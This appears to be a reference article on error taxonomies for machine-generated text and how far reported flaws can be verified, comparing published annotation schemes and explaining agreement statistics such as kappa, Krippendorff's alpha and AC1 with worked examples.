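# Types of error in generated text, ordered by how far each can be verified

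## Lists of error types for generated text

An error taxonomy is a list of defined flaw types that researchers use to label what is wrong in a text. Machine translation had such lists by 1991, and people who build other text-generating systems now use them too, because they can't tell from an overall quality score which flaws a text has. A score of three out of five might reflect a wrong date, a missing step in an explanation or a dull style. These flaws differ in how far anyone can verify them, since a reader can look up the date but two good editors may never agree about the style.

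Such flaws matter to ordinary readers especially in summarization and long-form question answering. In summarization, a system shortens a document, such as a news article or a novel, while keeping what is important. In long-form question answering, it answers a question with a paragraph or more of explanation. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built a collection of criticised answers called HaluQuestQA, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why it is taboo to talk about wages. A checker can compare a summary with the original document, but a long answer often comes with only the question.

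A checker can compare a text with a supplied source, with the world, or with itself. The first comparison tests faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything in the text. The second tests factual correctness, which is whether the text is true, whatever the source says. The third tests coherence, which is whether the parts of the text connect, agree with each other and make sense when read in order. A text can pass one of the first two tests and fail the other. In an example from *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021), a player scores three goals but the match data record only one, so a system that reports one goal is faithful to its data but wrong about the match.

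### What counts as an error

Van Miltenburg and colleagues define text errors as "countable instances of things that went wrong" that an observer can identify from the generated text. They judge what is wrong relative to the input data, an outside source of knowledge, or the purpose of the text. Purpose is the loosest of these standards. For example, a sentence's formality is an error only if the designers wanted informal prose.

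The definition treats errors as countable, so it excludes biases that show up only across thousands of outputs, as well as a system's habit of writing the same thing every time. It also doesn't cover causes, because the text is the only evidence. For this reason, Van Miltenburg and colleagues are wary of the words "hallucination" and "omission", which they take to describe what a system did, something nobody can reliably infer from the output.

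They had hoped to build a general taxonomy from the errors that other researchers reported, but found too few reports to work with. Of 71 papers that presented a text-generating system at three conferences between 2010 and 2020, five contained an error analysis, and more than half mentioned no errors.

### Marking spans and assigning types

Error annotation involves finding errors and sorting them by type. Usually an annotator marks a span of text, from a word to several sentences long, and gives it a type from the list. The result is a flaw report, which is the annotator's claim that the span has that type of flaw, often with a reason.

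*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) presents SCARECROW, a framework for marking errors in paragraphs that continue the opening sentence of a news article. Some of the paragraphs are by language models and some by journalists. A paid crowd worker selects the smallest span that contains a problem, picks one of ten error types, rates the severity from 1 to 3 and explains the choice in a sentence or so. Workers are told to mark the smallest span because researchers can widen it later but cannot narrow one that is too wide. If the same words have two problems, the worker marks them twice.

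Longer texts need a different annotation method. *SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) studied summaries of books and films that were 35 or 40 sentences long. Annotators read two to four sentences at a time and judged each segment against everything before it. When they found an inconsistency, they also marked the earlier passage it contradicted, so a later checker can compare the two passages. They marked whole sentences for an abrupt change of scene, because the error can't be traced to a single word.

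Some researchers label whole sentences instead of free spans. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators decide whether each sentence of a news summary was factual and, if it was not, choose a category of error. This avoids disagreements about where an error begins and ends, but van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that it also makes it impossible to count the individual errors within a sentence.

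Omissions are hard to annotate by marking text because the missing words are not there to mark. In *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, Huidrom and Belz (2023) have the annotator mark the omitted passage in the input, then an empty span in the output roughly where the content should have appeared. This requires an input passage to mark, and there may be none when the text answers an open question.

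Some errors could be assigned to more than one type. Suppose a match report contains the sentence "Player A scored two points", when Player A scored one and Player B scored two. The number is wrong if the sentence is about A, and the name is wrong if it is about B. Annotators normally choose the type by imagining the smallest repair, but changing the number and changing the name are equally small repairs. Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who give this example, doubt that a "true" category is always knowable. Their workarounds include splitting the credit between the types and giving annotators a fixed order of preference, such as name before number. A fixed order makes the labels consistent, but only by convention. The sentence is false whichever label is chosen, so annotators can disagree about the label and still agree that there is an error.

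### Five published lists

Much of what each list contains reflects how it was made. Pagnoni and colleagues worked largely from linguistic theory. Goyal and colleagues combined a theory of coherence with the errors they saw in model-written summaries. Dou and colleagues began with linguistic analysis and observed errors, then revised their list over pilot rounds in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations, keeping the error types that lay readers could notice. Sachdeva and colleagues chose five aspects that earlier studies had found important in long answers, and had specialists in fields such as law and physics mark the faults and justify each mark.

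The newest of the five concerns "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define the word, then sorted their replies into themes. Professional copy-editors tested the resulting codes on news articles and short answers to search queries, and the list took its final form after they met to discuss their disagreements.

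| List | Texts | Category names, by group |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK (Pagnoni and colleagues) | News summaries | *Semantic frame:* relation, entity, circumstance. *Discourse:* coreference, discourse link. *Content verifiability:* out of article, grammatical |
| SNaC (Goyal and colleagues) | Book and film summaries | *Coherence:* new character without introduction, missing reference to an event or object, abrupt scene transition, inconsistency. *Language:* repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, unclear coreference |
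| SCARECROW (Dou and colleagues) | News continuations | *Language:* grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent. *Factual:* bad math, encyclopedic, commonsense. *Reader issues:* needs Google, technical jargon |
| HaluQuestQA (Sachdeva and colleagues) | Long answers | *No groups:* question misconception, factuality, relevance, completeness, references |
| "Slop" (Shaib and colleagues) | News articles and short answers | *Information utility:* density, relevance. *Information quality:* factuality, bias. *Style quality:* structure, coherence, tone |

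The same term can cover different errors in different rows. The clearest case is coreference, the link between a pronoun and what it stands for. A pronoun that points to the wrong person changes who did what, and in FRANK coreference errors are factual errors. In SNaC, Goyal and colleagues classed unclear pronouns as language errors because they found that these rarely stopped a reader from following the story unless the grammar had also failed. The definitions explain part of this difference, since FRANK's category includes wrong antecedents and SNaC's covers only unclear ones. But a summary with an unclear "they" could still add to the count of factual errors in one study and the count of language errors in the other.

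The meaning of "coherence" varies even more. SNaC uses it for a whole group of errors, including contradictions and characters who appear without introduction. SCARECROW uses "incoherent" for confusing text that fits no other language error type, and gives self-contradiction its own category. The slop taxonomy treats coherence as a matter of style, and its coherence problems are poor sentence structure or organisation. Annotator agreement on "coherence" in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence of agreement in the others.

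A few of the categories do not meet van Miltenburg's definition of an error in generated text. A question misconception is a false assumption by the person asking. Dou and colleagues say that their reader issues are not errors as such, only places where a reader would need outside help.

### The search for common ground

Huidrom and Belz, of Dublin City University, have tried to find out how much such lists share, beginning with *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text* (2022). They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, and got 84 results, many of them author profiles or duplicates. After removing these and reading the rest, they kept 18 papers whose schemes included errors of meaning and added four that those papers cited. Half of the 22 schemes dealt with human writing, such as language learners' essays.

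The survey found little agreement among the papers. Eleven of the 22 named error types without defining them. Only two papers had compatible definitions, and those two shared a first author. Huidrom and Belz had trouble deciding whether 12 of the schemes were about accuracy (what a text conveys) or fluency (how well it reads). Nine of those 12 were for human writing, so the distinction seems easier to draw for generated text than the total suggests.

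The 2023 paper narrowed the question to content errors, where the information in the output differs from the information in the input. It compared 15 schemes: seven from the survey, three from a new search of the same archive, one cited in another paper and four the researchers already knew. None of the five lists in the table was among them. The researchers first collected every category with its definition, dropped those specific to one task, and grouped those that seemed to describe the same phenomenon under different names. They arranged the groups from broad to narrow in a tree of 40 types. They then merged the near-duplicates and removed properties that can belong to any error, such as its severity or whether it affects a name or a number, which left 15 types.

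At the top of the tree Huidrom and Belz report "virtually complete agreement" on a division into three, which they define partly by the repair each would need:

- An omission leaves out content that the output should have conveyed, and the repair is to add something.
- An addition brings in content that does not belong, and the repair is to remove it.
- A substitution tries to convey some part of the input and gets it wrong, and the repair is to replace it.

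The lists agree less further down, and even the same name can mean different things. In one 2020 scheme for summaries, "addition" meant irrelevant material copied from the source. In a 2017 scheme for translation, it meant words with no basis in the source, which is close to the opposite. Another translation scheme had a single type for omissions and additions.

The agreement at the top should also be treated with some caution. Huidrom and Belz added the heading "Content Substitution" themselves, to make the tree complete and balanced. Ten of the 15 schemes were for translation, where nearly everything in the input should reappear in the output, and only two were for summaries of ordinary text. A summary has to leave things out, so a missing detail is an error only if it mattered, and Huidrom and Belz accept that omission must be judged differently there. They had not yet tried the taxonomy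 with annotators when they published it. Huidrom (2025), in *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, later applied the top-level categories to spans in the output of several systems that turn structured data into sentences, a task that suits these categories well.

The consensus applies only partly to the five lists. An out-of-article statement in FRANK is an addition and a wrong entity is a substitution, but FRANK has no category for omission. Completeness in HaluQuestQA concerns omission, judged against what the question called for. The scheme does not cover tone and jargon, because they are not errors of content. Huidrom and Belz also limit their claim to tasks where an input largely determines the output. When a system writes freely, they consider false facts and faulty common sense fairly clear errors, but irrelevance much harder to judge.

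That last remark is about how well anyone can judge a flaw, and none of the five lists is ordered by this. The FRANK categories follow levels of language, from the single statement up to the links between statements. SCARECROW reflects what lay readers notice, and the slop taxonomy reflects what people who work with text complain about. Only FRANK has a group named for verifiability, and it oddly combines statements that have no basis in the article with sentences too garbled to compare with it. The reader issues in SCARECROW come close to the same idea. One of them, "Needs Google", marks a claim that a reader would have to look up, though Dou and colleagues told their workers not to do so.

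Schemes for classifying errors in data-to-text generation have included a "Not Checkable" label since at least 2020, and still do. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three of the researchers marked spans as Incorrect Fact, Not Checkable, Misleading or Other. A label like "Not Checkable" means that a checker could not confirm a particular statement with the material at hand. It does not show how far a checker could confirm a report of some other flaw, such as an abrupt change of scene or an irrelevant paragraph.

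## What it takes to check a reported flaw

A reader may be able to look up every fact in a paragraph and still not know whether an annotator was right to mark it as irrelevant.

How far anyone can verify a flaw report depends on three questions:

1. Is the standard fixed? The standard is the rule that separates a text with the flaw from a text without it. It is fixed if competent readers share it and it is precise enough to decide the case in hand.
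2. Can a checker get the deciding evidence? This may be a source document, a public record, a measurement or just the text itself.
3. Can a careful lay reader compare the two? Sometimes only a person with training in the subject can tell whether the evidence meets the standard.

The answers lead to four outcomes. This scheme is the reference's own and does not come from a published taxonomy.

| Standard fixed? | Evidence available? | Lay reader can compare? | Outcome | Example of a flaw report |
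|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Decisive check | The summary gives the wrong year for a treaty |
| Yes | Yes | No | Expert judgement | A step in a physics explanation does not follow |
| Yes | No | – | Undetermined | The summary misreports what two people said in private |
| No | – | – | Contested | The tone is too chatty |

The dashes mark questions that no longer matter. For example, until readers agree on a standard, nobody can say which evidence would decide the case. Experts also need a shared standard. If two historians disagree about what counts as a cause of a war, a report that an answer names the wrong cause is contested, however well qualified the historians are.

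The line between undetermined and contested resembles one that philosophers draw between two kinds of borderline case. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. People can't tell by looking, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. His case is borderline only relative to a method, and a better method may settle it. In an absolute borderline case, such as the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, no method would help because the question itself is incomplete.

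New evidence can settle an undetermined report. Some murder inquiries, for example, stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. A contested report involves disagreement about the standard, much as people disagree about how many grains make a heap, but the standards can be precise. If one editor limits sentences to 25 words and another to 40, they may disagree about whether a sentence of 30 words is too long.

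None of the three questions concerns how hard the flaw is to find. A reader might need a day to notice that a summary contradicts one page of a long novel, but once the annotator gives the page number, anyone can confirm it in a minute. A reader who dislikes a pompous tone will notice it from the first line but may never persuade anyone else. Difficulty matters only when the evidence exists in principle but nobody could gather it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, mentions the question of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. It has a definite answer, but no computer could count that far, so a report about it would be undetermined.

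### Uranium and the word "rare"

A flaw report that looks like a simple factual correction can depend on a standard that nobody has fixed. One question in HaluQuestQA is why some countries can't make nuclear weapons. A human-written answer gives the fuel as the reason, stating that "Uranium is a fairly rare element on its own" and that a bomb needs a very rare isotope, uranium-235. An expert marked the quoted remark as false. In the explanation that Sachdeva and colleagues print, the expert cites the World Nuclear Association for the claim that uranium is not rare and occurs in potentially recoverable concentrations.

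Anyone can consult the authority the expert names, but that doesn't settle whether uranium is rare, because no concentration marks the point at which an element becomes rare. The World Nuclear Association, in *Supply of Uranium*, does describe the metal as relatively common, and puts its average concentration in the continental crust at 2.8 parts per million. Uranium is hundreds of times more abundant than gold and about 20,000 times less abundant than iron. The Association's comparison, "approximately as common as tin or zinc", is also loose, since the crust holds about as much tin as uranium but roughly 25 times as much zinc.

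"Rare" can also mean hard to find in concentrations worth mining. The rare earth elements are rare only in this sense, since they are fairly abundant in the crust. The expert's point about recoverable concentrations fits this meaning, and the Association supports it by saying that economic concentrations of uranium are not uncommon. But the person who wrote the answer may have been comparing uranium with iron or copper. Naming the comparison would remove some of the doubt, but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "tall" still has borderline cases after someone has specified the group, and "rare for a metal" surely has them too.

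Chalmers describes a test, the method of elimination, for whether such a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word and try to say what they still disagree about. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably verbal. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet, for example, may struggle to find any remaining disagreement once they stop using the word "planet".

If they avoided the word "rare", the expert and the answerer could presumably agree that uranium makes up 2.8 parts per million of the Earth's crust. They might still disagree about whether a shortage of natural uranium is what stops countries from building a bomb, as the answer seems to imply. That question is substantive, and people who know the history of weapons programmes could judge it, so the expert may well have found a real flaw. It would have been easier to assess if the expert had reported that the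 answer exaggerates how hard it is to obtain natural uranium, rather than that the sentence is false. Chalmers adds that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the parties as well as the sentence. If the answerer had believed that uranium was as scarce as gold, for example, the figure for the crust would have been enough to show the mistake.

Existing tests of whether a claim is verifiable might not catch this problem. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adopts a definition of a fact as something that can be objectively verified as true or false, which gives little help with "rare". *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reuses a more detailed test from FactBench, an earlier benchmark. A language model reads only the claim and judges whether it avoids vague terms, identifies everything it refers to and is free of opinion. But the instructions also allow ambiguous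 terms that imply a measurable tendency, so "fairly rare" could pass. A precise claim about an unrecorded conversation could also pass, because the test doesn't check whether any evidence exists.

### Dates, private conversations and needless paragraphs

Few reported flaws can be settled as reliably as a wrong date, but some dates depend on a convention. The Bolsheviks seized power on 25 October 1917 by the calendar then used in Russia, and on 7 November by the modern one. Nobody can settle a complaint about either date without knowing which calendar the text should follow.

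Two flaw reports about the same sentence can have different outcomes. Suppose a summary of a political memoir says two ministers made a deal in private, and no record of their conversation exists. If an annotator reports the sentence as false, the standard is clear, because the ministers either made the deal or did not. But without evidence, the report is undetermined. If the annotator instead reports that the memoir mentions no such deal, anyone with the book can check.

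Whether a reported flaw can be verified depends a good deal on the evidence the checker has. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) split reviews of papers from two machine-learning conferences into 800 claims. Two language models judged whether each claim had support, and a human decided where they differed. The final label was "Not Determined" for 359 claims when the models saw only the paper under review, and for 84 when they saw only the discussion between authors and reviewers. Authors are not neutral about criticism of their own work, so the lower figure does not mean that the discussion settled the other claims correctly. The label also seems to cover both claims that lacked evidence and claims about matters like novelty, which may have lacked a standard to judge them by.

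Some true statements later become false. Miners count a deposit as an orebody only if they can recover the metal economically. The World Nuclear Association notes that no granite is currently a uranium orebody, but that this could change if prices rose enough. If it did change, whether the sentence "granite is not a uranium orebody" was an error would depend on which date matters. A summary of an old article should presumably match the article, while a person who asks a question today wants an answer that is true today. Once the evaluator has specified the date, the check is usually decisive.

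To check whether a paragraph is needless, a reader can compare it with the question, which takes no training on an everyday topic. The only thing missing is an agreed standard for what counts as needless, because some readers want background and others want a quick answer. One expert in HaluQuestQA justified marking a passage irrelevant by writing that it "does not contribute to the answer", which only restates the complaint.

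### Single reports and whole categories

These cases suggest that how far a flaw can be verified depends on the individual report rather than its category. Reports about a wrong date, a secret deal and the rarity of uranium could all be classed as "factual error", yet they end in three different outcomes. Ranking the categories can therefore show only a tendency.

Even checks against a supplied document vary in this way. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) drew on 14 collections of examples that test whether a document supports a statement. A language model first read the statements without their documents, and the researchers discarded those it judged ambiguous or unverifiable, about 42% of the examples. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" means. Among the 1,749 examples in the resulting set, the researchers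 still found 159 (9.1%) that were ambiguous and 117 with the wrong label. The true numbers may be higher, because people inspected only the 344 examples flagged by an automatic screening.

The causes of ambiguity that Seo and colleagues describe correspond fairly well to the three questions:

- In 38% of the ambiguous examples, the document was incomplete or referred to the point only indirectly, so the evidence was weak.
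- In 30%, the wording allowed more than one reading, and in another 10% it was unclear how exact a number had to be. If a document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000, the checker needs a standard for rounding.
- In 20%, the comparison required knowledge from outside the document, such as the fact that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

The remaining few had other causes. All these examples belong to what looks like the simplest type of check, and the researchers had already tried to remove the unclear ones.

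A very broad category may not predict how easily a claim can be settled. In the *Peerify* data, a language model tagged 444 claims as objective and 356 as subjective. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found that the objective claims needed a human tie-breaker slightly more often, in 41.4% of cases against 38.2%. The gap is small enough to be chance, and it reflects disagreement between two models, not between people. But if objective claims were much easier to settle, we would expect them to need a tie-breaker less often.

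Ordering narrow categories of error by how far they can be verified can help an evaluator decide which check to try first. The order seems useless for categories as broad as "objective", because single reports vary so much that the evaluator will have to ask the three questions about every report anyway. Suppose an evaluator has 500 flaw reports and one afternoon. If most reports of wrong dates end in a decisive check and few reports of needless paragraphs do, it makes sense to look up the dates first. Before paying a second reader to judge the paragraphs, the evaluator could ask whether anyone has said how much background the text should contain. How well this works depends on how consistently reports in a category can be settled, which is an empirical question. A report's category alone is not a reason to accept it.

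### Stipulating a standard

A more capable checker helps little when there is no standard to check against. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5 on four labelling tasks from education. One task was to rate how far a teacher's reply built on what a student had said. The researchers used the errors of two trained human annotators to estimate how much of each model's error came from ambiguity in the task. GPT-5 made fewer errors overall, but the error due to ambiguity changed by less than 1% on every task.

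Some of that stability comes from the formula. For each kind of error, Xu and colleagues calculate the part due to the task as

$$\frac{H}{H+M}\times M,$$

where *H* is the human error rate and *M* is the model's. If humans err on 10% of items and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the result moves only from 8% to 7.5%. So the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, though it is hard to see how any checker could apply a line that nobody has drawn.

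When readers do not share a standard, an evaluator can stipulate one. Readers disagree about whether an answer is too long, but anyone can check by counting whether it has more than 200 words. A style guide sets such standards for spelling and forms of address, and a marking rubric can set them for content.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for the careful replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one, useful in further work and, where possible, simple. Usefulness could outweigh similarity, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish although the everyday concept had included them. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical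 problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so if a problem disappears when the language improves, it was not a real problem.

Carnap's reply is less convincing for flaws in a text. Readers who say that an answer is too long often mean that it wastes their time, and a word limit doesn't resolve that complaint. A 200-word limit would pass a padded answer of 190 words and fail a dense one of 210. The check settles whether the text follows the rule, but not whether the rule captures the quality readers care about, which is a question of what psychologists call construct validity.

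A medicine leaflet can use the official word for a risk correctly and still mislead many of its readers. European guidelines link words for the frequency of side effects to numerical ranges, and a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 4,000 counts as "rare". A checker with the figures can easily tell whether a leaflet uses the word correctly. But in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 24% of participants chose "rare" for that frequency, while 34% chose "uncommon". In a study of 120 patients taking statins, described in the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, the word "rare" led to an average risk estimate of 18%, against 2.1% for the equivalent number. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis, also found that the official words lead people to overestimate risks, and that words had more effect than numbers on whether people would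 take the drug.

Judging a text by a rule has less of a drawback when the rule matches what the reader wants. If a newspaper has room for 200 words, a 210-word summary is too long, whatever its other merits.

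## Finding a flaw, confirming it, and what annotator agreement measures

Researchers seldom test directly whether a reported flaw can be confirmed or ruled out. Instead, they usually have several annotators label the same texts independently and treat agreement as a sign that the category is clear. This is a reasonable shortcut because researchers can calculate agreement without an answer key, and careful annotators should reach the same verdict if the standard is fixed and the evidence is available.

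Reasoning from agreement back to verifiability is much riskier. Two annotators may agree that a summary has no errors because neither noticed the wrong name in the last line. They may disagree because only one checked the right page. Annotators have to find a flaw and then decide whether it is one. Whether a reported flaw can be verified depends only on the second step, but an agreement score reflects both. Xu and colleagues similarly complain that a single kappa score combines unavoidable disagreement about an ambiguous task with slips due to tiredness or inattention.

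### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 summaries. Both find no flaw in 90. The first alone reports a flaw in five, and the second alone reports a flaw in the other five. Their raw agreement is 0.90, although they did not agree on any flaw.

Statisticians try to correct for this by asking how much agreement the annotators would have reached by guessing. The best-known measure is the psychologist Jacob Cohen's kappa:

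$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Here, both annotators report a flaw in 5% of the summaries. If they handed out labels at random at that rate, they would agree on a flaw in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases and on no flaw in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more annotators.

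Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled everyone's labels and reassigned them at random. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can also treat 2 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 2 versus 3. In the example, *D*<sub>o</sub> is 0.10 and *D*<sub>e</sub> is about 0.095, so alpha is also about −0.05. Many researchers treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) use this threshold but suspect that it may be unrealistic for detailed marking of translation errors.

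The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. Gwet assumed that annotators guess only on items they find hard, and that few items are hard when almost all the labels are the same. With two labels, chance agreement is

$$p_e=2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where *π* is the average share of texts that the annotators report as flawed. In the example *π* is 0.05, which makes chance agreement 0.095 and AC1 (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

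The same labels therefore give a kappa of −0.05 and an AC1 of 0.89, both calculated correctly. AC1 is high because the annotators passed the same 90 summaries, while kappa is near zero because they never flagged the same one. Shaib and colleagues report both measures in the slop study, where the two can also be far apart.

Kappa would be −0.05 whether the annotators accepted or rejected each other's reports after exchanging them, although it seems the more relevant measure because the ten disputed summaries matter most for whether flaw reports can be verified. If each annotator immediately accepted the other's five reports, the flaws would be easy to confirm, and the low score would reflect only how easy they were to miss. If each rejected the other's five, the annotators would probably have different standards.

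### Rare types of error

Agreement also depends on how common a flaw is. Suppose two annotators make mistakes independently of each other. Each catches a certain flaw in 80% of the texts that have it and wrongly reports it in 2% of the texts that don't. The table shows their expected agreement when half the texts have the flaw and when one in a hundred does.

| Texts with the flaw | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
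|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both rows. When the flaw is rare, most of their reports are false alarms, and these usually fall on different texts. Kappa drops as a result, while raw agreement and AC1 rise because the annotators agree on so many clean texts. A low kappa for a rare type of error may therefore be a poor measure of how clear its definition is.

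Almaghout and colleagues at Apple found extremely low agreement on many rare categories when professional annotators marked errors in translations. Their score, F1, is 1 if two annotators always mark overlapping spans and give them the same category, and 0 if they never do. F1 excludes texts in which neither annotator marks an error, so the pair with 100 summaries would score 0. In a public collection of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, the most common category, but 0.04 for both currency formats and name formats, and 0.02 for faulty text breaks.

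Rarity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also studied translated web pages in 70 language pairs, where errors in the format of dates, currencies and times were among the rarest, yet agreement on them was between 0.22 and 0.25. Grammar errors were far more common, but agreement on them was only 0.10, and for awkward style it was 0.13. A date's format either follows the target country's convention or does not, while readers have different ideas of what is awkward, so a difference in standards could explain the gap between those two scores. The low score for grammar is harder to explain. Annotators may have put the same mistake under different headings, or skipped small ones.

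These figures are not very stable. Agreement on currency formats was 0.23 for the web pages and 0.04 for the public collection, which had different annotators and used a different annotation platform. Some scores for rare categories may also be based on as few as five passages, because Almaghout and colleagues excluded only categories with fewer than that. Ranking rare types of error by these scores alone would be a mistake.

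Very high agreement can be just as hard to interpret. On a third set of translations, annotators gave each translation an overall score, and alpha was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair. The main exception was English to Egyptian Arabic, where it was above 0.90. Almaghout and colleagues estimated from samples that about 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the annotators consistently gave such translations a zero, as instructed. The high alpha shows that people can apply a simple rule reliably, but not that they would agree about the quality of a translation into the right variety.

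### Errors that agreeing annotators missed

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested whether high agreement among annotators means that they have found the errors. They collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, typically less than a page long, and had three language models summarise each one in about a paragraph, which gave 96 summaries. A summary was unfaithful if it misrepresented a detail of the story or added one the story did not support. Annotators were told to ignore commentary, such as a remark about the story's theme.

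The choice of annotators greatly affected the results. In a first test, four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four freelancers hired through Upwork labelled each summary. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the freelancers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45% when they did the task themselves. Annotators who pass almost everything also agree almost all the time, so a researcher who chose a group by raw agreement could easily have chosen the worst one.

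Subbiah and colleagues continued with Upwork and compared three protocols:

- **Line by line.** Three annotators judged every sentence of each summary and explained any error they reported. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Experts.** Three of the researchers labelled each summary as a whole, then discussed every disagreement until they had a single verdict. This took about ten hours in total.
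- **Proposed flaws.** The language model GPT-4 suggested several possible inconsistencies for each summary, with reasons. Three new workers accepted or rejected each suggestion and then labelled the summary.

The researchers then merged the results, accepting every error from the first two protocols and checking those from the third by hand. According to the merged list, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

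| Protocol | Fleiss' kappa | Summaries marked unfaithful | Of these, on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line by line | 0.85 | 35 | 35 |
| Experts | 0.27 (before discussion) | 43 | 43 |
| Proposed flaws | 0.23 | 65 | 50 |

The line-by-line protocol had by far the highest agreement but found the fewest unfaithful summaries. Its annotators missed 25 of the 60, even though their kappa of 0.85 would normally be enough for researchers to treat the labels as the truth. The experts missed 17, including 11 that the line-by-line annotators caught. All three protocols detected the same 20, mostly summaries with mistakes about central events. The other 40 tended to have errors in small details or slight twists of meaning.

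The kappa values in the table are not strictly comparable, because 0.85 is for single sentences and the other two are for whole summaries. If two annotators differ over one sentence in six, they still agree on the other five, but they may give the summary opposite labels. The gap between 0.85 and 0.27 therefore overstates how much more consistent the line-by-line annotators were, though the difference in units doesn't account for the 25 summaries they missed.

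Many of these errors are easy to confirm. In one story, a man turns down a woman and his husband then insults her. The summary attributes both actions to the same man. Only the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this mistake, but anyone can confirm it by rereading the two lines of dialogue.

A few cases are less clear than Subbiah and colleagues suggest. Their leading example of an error that is obvious once someone points it out comes from a story whose narrator invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day, kills her and eats her heart. According to the summary, he dreams of finding love, which the researchers count as a misreading. But the narrator says at the end that he will find a new love next year, so a reader could defend the summary as a fair account of his view. If some of the 60 verdicts are contested in this way, the line-by-line annotators missed somewhat fewer real errors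 than the table shows. There may also be errors that none of the three protocols found.

### Disagreement that comes from poor searching

The experts' results illustrate the opposite problem. They settled every disagreement by discussion, but their initial agreement was low enough to make faithfulness to a one-page story look like a matter of opinion. Before they talked, all three gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries, so any two of them agreed about 64% of the time, which is not much better than chance for a yes-or-no label. Subbiah and colleagues took this as a sign that even experts struggle to catch every error.

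This is good evidence that the experts had mostly missed details rather than applied different standards. However, the researchers had removed stories too ambiguous for them to agree on, and people in a discussion sometimes give way without being convinced.

Annotators who search poorly can report errors that aren't there as well as miss real ones. For *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers checked short promotional lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They marked anything that contradicted the description, took it out of context or did not appear in it. Two workers checked each text, and they agreed poorly, with an F1 of about 0.3 even when any overlap between their marks counted as agreement. The standard was fairly clear for most of the task, because workers could look for each detail in the description.

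Many workers don't seem to have looked carefully. Only 24% passed both attention checks, one of which was to notice that a hotel in Dubai does not have views across the Hudson River. Specialists at the travel company trivago later reviewed 60 of the workers' marks and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they could not find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. False marks were more common for long descriptions, but agreement was slightly higher there, perhaps because both workers failed to find the same details and so agreed on errors that did not exist.

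The clearest separation of finding errors from confirming them is in *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators marked errors in translated news, and then a translator reviewed each marked text without knowing who had made the marks. The reviewer could delete or change marks and add new ones.

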